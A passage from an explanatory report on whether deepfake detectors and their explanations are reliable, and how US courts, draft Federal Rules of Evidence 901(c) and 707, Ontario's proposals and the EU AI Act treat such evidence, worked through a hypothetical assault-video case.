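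Durán also denies that accuracy alone establishes reliability. One image classifier was reportedly about 95% accurate at separating photographs of criminals from those of other people. Durán considers it unreliable because it used facial features and had no connection with any theory of crime. *Beyond transparency* (2025) uses a similar case to argue that transparency could justify believing such a verdict, while computational reliabilism would reject the verdict.

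Anyone who gives this reply concedes to Rudin that some insight into what a system responds to can be part of the evidence that it is reliable. Nobody can object that a system uses facial features without knowing that it does. Likewise, the researchers could discount the speech detector's gain from measuring silences only because they knew where the gain came from. Durán and Jongsma accept this point when they count transparency as one of several indicators of reliability.

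### Can an explanation show that the tests no longer apply?

Reliabilists and their critics can agree that a detector's good record supports its verdict only in cases like those tested. They still dispute whether an explanation can show that a case is different. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment used, not disease. Rudin argues that an interpretable model, or even an added explanation, would have exposed this. A hospital with different equipment would then know not to rely on the network's past accuracy.

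An explanation could give a similar warning about the flag on the assault video, for example by showing that the score came mainly from compression. A "genuine" label is harder to question. If the detector does not respond to the traces a new generator leaves, it processes the fake much like a genuine clip, and a faithful explanation may show nothing unusual. Showing the most similar stored examples might not help either, because the tool would choose them using the same features it used when it missed the fake. Heat maps are also poor warnings, since Biswas found them least faithful on such generators.

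A laboratory can measure whether a tool's explanations give useful warnings by keeping one generator out of the detector's training and calibration, then comparing the explanations for that generator's fakes with those for familiar ones. Suppose a warning such as "unlike known examples" appears on 30% of the unfamiliar fakes and 10% of the familiar ones. If a fake initially has a 50% chance of coming from the unfamiliar generator, a warning raises that chance to 75%. Without a warning, the chance falls only to 44%, which offers little reassurance. The laboratory should repeat the test with several generators, because warnings that work for one may fail for another.

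The examiner can also make checks that do not depend on the tool's explanation. If the police received the assault video before anyone had access to the new generator, that generator cannot have made it. If the dates do not rule the generator out, the laboratory can retest the detector on fakes from it. If the laboratory cannot access the generator, the examiner should report that the ratio of 8.75 has not been tested for the defence's allegation, however specific the tool's explanation is.

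## What do courts require of a detector and its explanation?

The judge in the assault trial may have to rule before the laboratory gets access to the new generator. The judge has to decide whether the jury may see the phone video and, separately, whether it may hear that a detector labelled the video "fake". To show the video, the prosecution has to authenticate it. US courts apply a higher standard to the detector's result, which has to be reliable enough to count as expert evidence. A committee of judges and lawyers has drafted new rules for both kinds of evidence. In the deepfake disputes courts have decided so far, witnesses, metadata and missing evidence mattered much more than detectors.

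### Different standards for the video and the detector

The Federal Rules of Evidence apply in US federal courts, and many states model their own rules on them. Under Rule 901, a party that offers a video must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to be convinced. Testimony from someone who recognises the people or the place is often enough.

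Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, is stricter. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A judge who suspects that the assault video is fake may therefore have to let the jury see it, because reasonable jurors could find it genuine. But the judge must exclude the detector's result if he or she thinks the detector is probably unreliable.

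### What carried weight in the cases

Daniel Capra, a law professor and reporter to the US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, summarised recent deepfake disputes for the committee's May 2026 meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, the plaintiffs submitted two videos that supposedly showed a witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski compared them with a genuine video of the witness. In the submitted videos, the accent, pauses and gestures were different, and the mouth movements did not match the words. According to one video's metadata, it was recorded on an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account required features that Apple introduced only with the iPhone 15.

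Kolakowski dismissed the whole case as a sanction. Capra calls the fake one of the worst ever, so the same comparison might not expose a better fake. The impossible phone model would have been suspicious even if the picture had been convincing. Kolakowski also had doubts about other exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them.

In *State v. Amyda*, the victim was asleep during the assault and could not describe it from memory. Brown explains that Iowa's rules did not require testimony from anyone who had seen the abuse or operated the camera, so the victim's recognition of the room and the tattoo was enough to authenticate the video. The defence also relied on the best-evidence rule, which can exclude a copy if the original's authenticity is genuinely in question. Well-known deepfakes of other people did not raise such a question about this video. The assault video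 at issue here is also a copy, but the detector flagged that particular recording, so the flag could support the argument that failed in Iowa.

A federal court in Virginia accepted similar evidence in *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026). The defendant said that a recording of a phone call was a deepfake, and the court held a hearing. It found the recording authentic based on testimony from someone who knew the defendant's voice. Capra objects that a good voice clone can fool such a witness.

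New York's highest court was more demanding in *Matter of M.S.* It applied a test from *People v. Patterson* (1999), which requires a witness to the event, someone who operated the equipment, or testimony that the video accurately represents what was in front of the camera, according to amNewYork's *Child abuse ruling splits state high court on how to defend against*. The mother had confirmed that screenshots showed her daughter and her former boyfriend, but neither she nor her children testified at trial, according to Mondaq's *New York's Highest Court Grapples With Video Evidence*. Police had obtained the boyfriend's devices, but nobody offered evidence from them. These gaps made it harder to answer doubts about a video that came from a hacker's computer.

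In her dissent, Judge Madeline Singas argued that AI could not produce photorealistic fake video when the abuse took place. Her argument depends on a reliable date, and the claim that the camera was accessed in 2019 came from the hacker, according to Mondaq's *New York Court Of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments To Challenge Admission*.

An unsupported suspicion of tampering usually fails when the other side can document the file's history. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Las Vegas casino said somebody had inserted fake speech into police and surveillance recordings. He pointed to a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's footage. The police and the casino submitted sworn statements that the files were in their original form, and a forensic analyst supported the casino. The plaintiff offered no evidence in reply, and the judge, who had watched the footage, rejected the claim.

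### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that deepfakes give people who want to deny genuine evidence. The more the public knows about deepfakes, the more believable a false denial becomes. Police1 therefore advises investigators to ask whether they can prove that a recording is what they say it is and explain how they know.

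Courts sometimes let such denials reach a jury. The defence in *Amyda* argued at trial, without evidence, that the video was fake, and Iowa's intermediate appeal court treated this as a question for the jury. In *United States v. Martinez* (2026), a federal court in California refused to let a defendant inspect the government's wiretap equipment, but left him free to tell the jury that the recordings were fabricated.

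Judges can prevent this under existing law. Rule 403 lets them exclude evidence that is likely to confuse or prejudice a jury much more than it helps. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeal court approved the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York reversed a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without any basis.

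A detector can appear to support someone who falsely claims that a genuine clip is fake. The laboratory's detector flags 8% of genuine phone clips sent through the messaging app. If 100 people made this false claim about such clips and ran that detector, it would label about eight of the clips fake. Trying several detectors would raise that number. A court that accepts a single flag as a reason for doubt should therefore ask how many tools the party tried.

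Fabricated evidence can do at least as much harm. In a Texas case reported to the committee, an informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The court never ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The government dropped the case without explanation, and the details emerged only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

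### The two steps of draft Rule 901(c)

The committee has drafted an addition to Rule 901 that would discourage baseless denials and make it harder to admit fabricated evidence. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, sets out the text in a May 2026 report (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The draft has two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did.
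2. If the party succeeds, the court admits the item only if the side offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial. At the second step, testimony from someone who recognises the people in a video would ordinarily not be enough. Capra told the committee that the draft would change the results in both *M.S.*, where nobody had produced evidence of fabrication, and *Burnley*, where recognising the voice would not have been enough to answer a credible challenge.

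In the assault video example, if one disputed recording in ten is fake, the detector's flag raises the probability that the video is fake to 49%. A reasonable juror who started out slightly more suspicious could conclude that the video is probably fake, so the flag might satisfy the first step. If the examiner also confirms the impossible shadow, the probability rises to 92%. The prosecution would then probably fail at the second step unless it could explain the shadow or find the original file. If the original is on the phone, the probability falls to 19%, and the video could go to the jury. Courts do not have to calculate such figures, but a checked claim could decide whether the jury sees the recording.

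At the second step, the judge might also consider a detector's result that the jury would never hear. Under Rule 104(a), a judge deciding whether evidence is admissible is not bound by the other evidence rules, except those on privilege. The draft leaves open whether a detector's result must satisfy Rule 702 before it can count at the first step. If it doesn't have to, a party could use a score from an unvalidated tool to force the prosecution to prove authenticity.

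### The dispute over draft Rule 901(c)

Capra's main argument for the draft is that the existing standard is too low once there is real evidence of a deepfake. Even then, a video can reach the jury if a witness recognises the people in it, although a deepfake is designed to make them recognisable. Furman adds that jurors find it hard to disregard a recording once they have seen or heard it. Capra also expects judges to become better than jurors at assessing deepfake claims, because judges see many cases.

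Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the US Department of Justice, asked how anyone could satisfy the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra replied that the evidence could be the file's origin on a particular device or its place among other genuine files. Furman worried that a defendant might satisfy the first step too easily, with a sworn statement denying being the person in the video. Shapiro also doubted that judges would be better gatekeepers and feared that the rule would encourage claims that delay trials and force the government to hire experts.

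Some committee members saw no need for a special rule, since courts have long dealt with forgeries and knowingly offering a fake is a crime. In an essay that Capra quotes, the law professor Ed Cheng makes the related argument that if fakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and rely more on the witnesses who present them. The law has no special rules for most other evidence that jurors overestimate, such as eyewitness identifications.

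Cheng's adjustment would change the prior odds for every recording, genuine or fake, so it would not help a jury tell whether a particular one was fake. A complainant with a genuine video would lose credibility because other people make fakes. Capra also expects a long period in which deepfakes would fool jurors before their expectations caught up. These are good reasons to require evidence about the particular recording, but they do not show that judges can assess that evidence well.

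### The detector as expert evidence

If the examiner testifies about the detector, Rule 702 already applies. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed factors that judges can use to assess a scientific method. No single factor is decisive. The laboratory's detector might fare as follows:

| *Daubert* factor | The detector in the assault case |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test the method and has done so | The laboratory tested it on phone clips of known origin, sent through the same app |
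| Peer review and publication | A paper may describe the design, but the supplier may have changed the product since |
| Known or potential error rate | It missed 30% of fakes and flagged 8% of genuine clips; the rates for the new generator are unknown |
| Standards for using it | The laboratory fixed the threshold and settings in advance and wrote down its protocol |
| General acceptance by specialists | Hard to show while detectors give such different results on the same material |

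None of these factors requires the detector to give reasons. A judge could admit a well-tested black box, and a fluent explanation would not make up for missing error rates. Reasons matter more when the court decides whether the expert applied the method reliably to the case. If a faithful explanation showed that the score came mainly from compression, the defence could not rely on tests that used only clean footage.

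A legal article in the committee's papers criticises tools that report an "86% likelihood" of a deepfake without accounting for whether compression or ordinary editing could have produced the same signs. An expert can fix this by comparing how often the finding occurs in fakes and in genuine recordings, but the necessary data may be hard to get. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), many of the most capable tools are proprietary, and their makers are reluctant to reveal how they work. A reliability hearing would probably require error rates, details of the training data and validation studies.

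Some states, including New York, still use the older *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. *Frye* would be harder for a new detector to pass than *Daubert*, because good results from a single laboratory do not show that specialists accept the method.

The prosecution may also need more than one witness. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury what another analyst had written in a testimonial report. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may even rely on such a report. If a colleague measured the shadows in the assault video without knowing the detector's result, that colleague might have to testify too.

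### Draft Rule 707 and the unexplained machine

Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers a machine's conclusion without an expert. A police officer could upload the assault video to a detector, print the result and give it to the court without knowing how the tool works. Draft Rule 707 would subject that printout to the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. A certificate that the printout came from the tool would not meet those requirements, because it would not show that the result was reliable.

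The draft would not cover every use of software. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, distinguished copying a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from using AI to infer relationships from them. By the same reasoning, a detector's score would need an expert, though a file's hash might not. The officer might also ask a general-purpose chatbot. In a NewsGuard test cited in the committee's papers, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini failed to identify 78% to 95% of videos from OpenAI's Sora generator after the visible watermarks had been removed. Newer chatbots may do better, but they would need to be tested.

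The May 2026 version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The side offering the result would have to give notice. The committee's explanatory note suggests that the judge consider:

- whether the training data represent the kind of case before the court;
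- whether anyone has validated the system under sufficiently similar conditions;
- what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the result;
- whether independent evaluators have tested it, and whether the other side can get access to it;
- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works.

According to the note, the judge should in most cases find that a system nobody can explain has not been shown to be reliable. But an expert can overcome this problem by explaining how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

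This exception could matter more than the general rule, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reached a particular score. It also brings the draft close to the reliabilist view that a good record can justify relying on an opaque method. The note does not define a low error rate, so a judge might decide that a detector that misses 30% of fakes and flags 8% of genuine clips makes too many errors, even though its flags are still useful evidence.

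Of the 59 written public comments on the version published in August 2025, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, while the Department of Justice said the problem had yet to appear in court. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a fear that trial lawyers would find it harder to use surveillance footage and location data. The committee responded by replacing the broad term "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence".

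Cost is harder to fix by redrafting. A defendant who cannot afford an expert might be unable to use a detector's result or challenge one. Some commenters wanted to require an expert in every case, which would make cross-examination possible but increase the cost. The committee preferred to keep the exception that allows other proof in place of an expert. This exception could help a poor defendant if an independent body had published good tests of the same version of the tool on similar footage.

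### Why the committee is waiting

In January 2026, the Federal Judicial Center asked federal trial judges whether anyone had challenged a recording or photograph in their courts as a deepfake. Of the 931 judges who responded, 15 said yes, and ten of those had seen only one such challenge in 2024 and 2025. Among judges with no experience of deepfake challenges, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking into one, much as the draft does. When they described that showing, only 3% asked for expert evidence, while 42% mentioned some minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement.

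The survey shows that challenges are rare, but deepfakes could be more common, since a fake that nobody suspects goes unchallenged. The survey also left out state courts, where Furman thinks more of these disputes may arise, for example in family cases. Of the judges who had never faced a challenge, 55% wanted a new rule, compared with 5 of the 15 who had. Fifteen judges are too few to show that experience makes judges less interested in a rule.

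The committee decided in May not to publish either draft and to consult lawyers and technical experts first. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that speakers at the panels on October 15, 2026, struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Experts from OpenAI and Meta warned that it would become harder to tell whether recordings were genuine, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also reports. Baker Botts says the committee appears split.

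Neither draft is in force. Furman had told the committee that even if it published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could not take effect before December 1, 2028. The decision to wait adds about another year.

Judges will have to use the existing rules until then. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* argues that judges mainly need training in what AI can and cannot do. It gives the example of a Florida court that used existing tests when it first considered DNA evidence in 1988. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have also published questions that judges can ask about a suspicious item without a detector, including where it came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what else supports it.

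### Ontario and the European Union

Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has proposed rules that cover both AI evidence and challenges to its authenticity. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) reports that parties would have to disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts. Under the consultation draft, a challenged item would be inadmissible unless the side offering it showed that its value as evidence probably exceeded its prejudicial effect. A court applying that test might exclude a recording as too prejudicial even if it was slightly more likely to be genuine than fake. The rules would apply only to civil cases, such as a claim for damages over the assault. The Toronto Lawyers' Association argued that existing law could deal with AI evidence.

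The EU's AI Act regulates the tools and their use, but does not govern what evidence a court may admit. It lists as high-risk the AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions. Suppliers will have to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. A defence lawyer could challenge those figures, although a general accuracy figure would not show how the detector performs on compressed phone footage. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but a police force could explain that role without showing which pixels produced the score.

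### What would happen to the heat map and the paragraph?

No court appears to have ruled on a deepfake detector's heat map or written rationale. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to the heat map over the defendant's mouth and the paragraph about blurred teeth.

| Rule | Heat map | Paragraph about blurred teeth |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 | Would not prevent authentication by a witness | Would not prevent authentication by a witness |
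| Rule 702 | The examiner would have to show that the mapping method is reliable, for example by covering regions | The examiner would have to say how often genuine phone footage shows the same blur |
| Draft Rule 707 | Would not replace validation of the detector | Would not explain the score if a separate model wrote it |
| Draft Rule 901(c), first step | Adds little to the score | Weak evidence of fabrication, because the blur is common |
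| Ontario's civil proposal | Disclosure of the system; possible exclusion as prejudicial | Disclosure of the system and any prompt; possible exclusion as prejudicial |
| EU AI Act | May help users interpret the output, but does not make it admissible | May help users interpret the output, but does not make it admissible |

Labelling a detector's written explanation as AI-generated might not make it fair to use. In *State v. Horcasitas*, an Arizona appeal court overturned a sentence because the judge had relied on an AI recreation of a dead victim. Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, explains that the video presented a sister's imagined words as the victim's own, and that disclosing its artificial origin did not cure this. The parallel is loose because the case concerned fairness at sentencing, but a rationale that one model writes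 for another model's score also attributes reasons to a source that did not supply them. A lawyer could object to the words "the detector found" even if everyone knew that software had written the explanation.

The examiner could show the jury the impossible shadow by drawing the lines and explaining the geometry, and could testify about the measurement under Rule 702 without having to show that the detector was reliable. The examiner should still disclose that the detector's output led them to check the shadow, so that the prosecution can ask which other shadows they measured.
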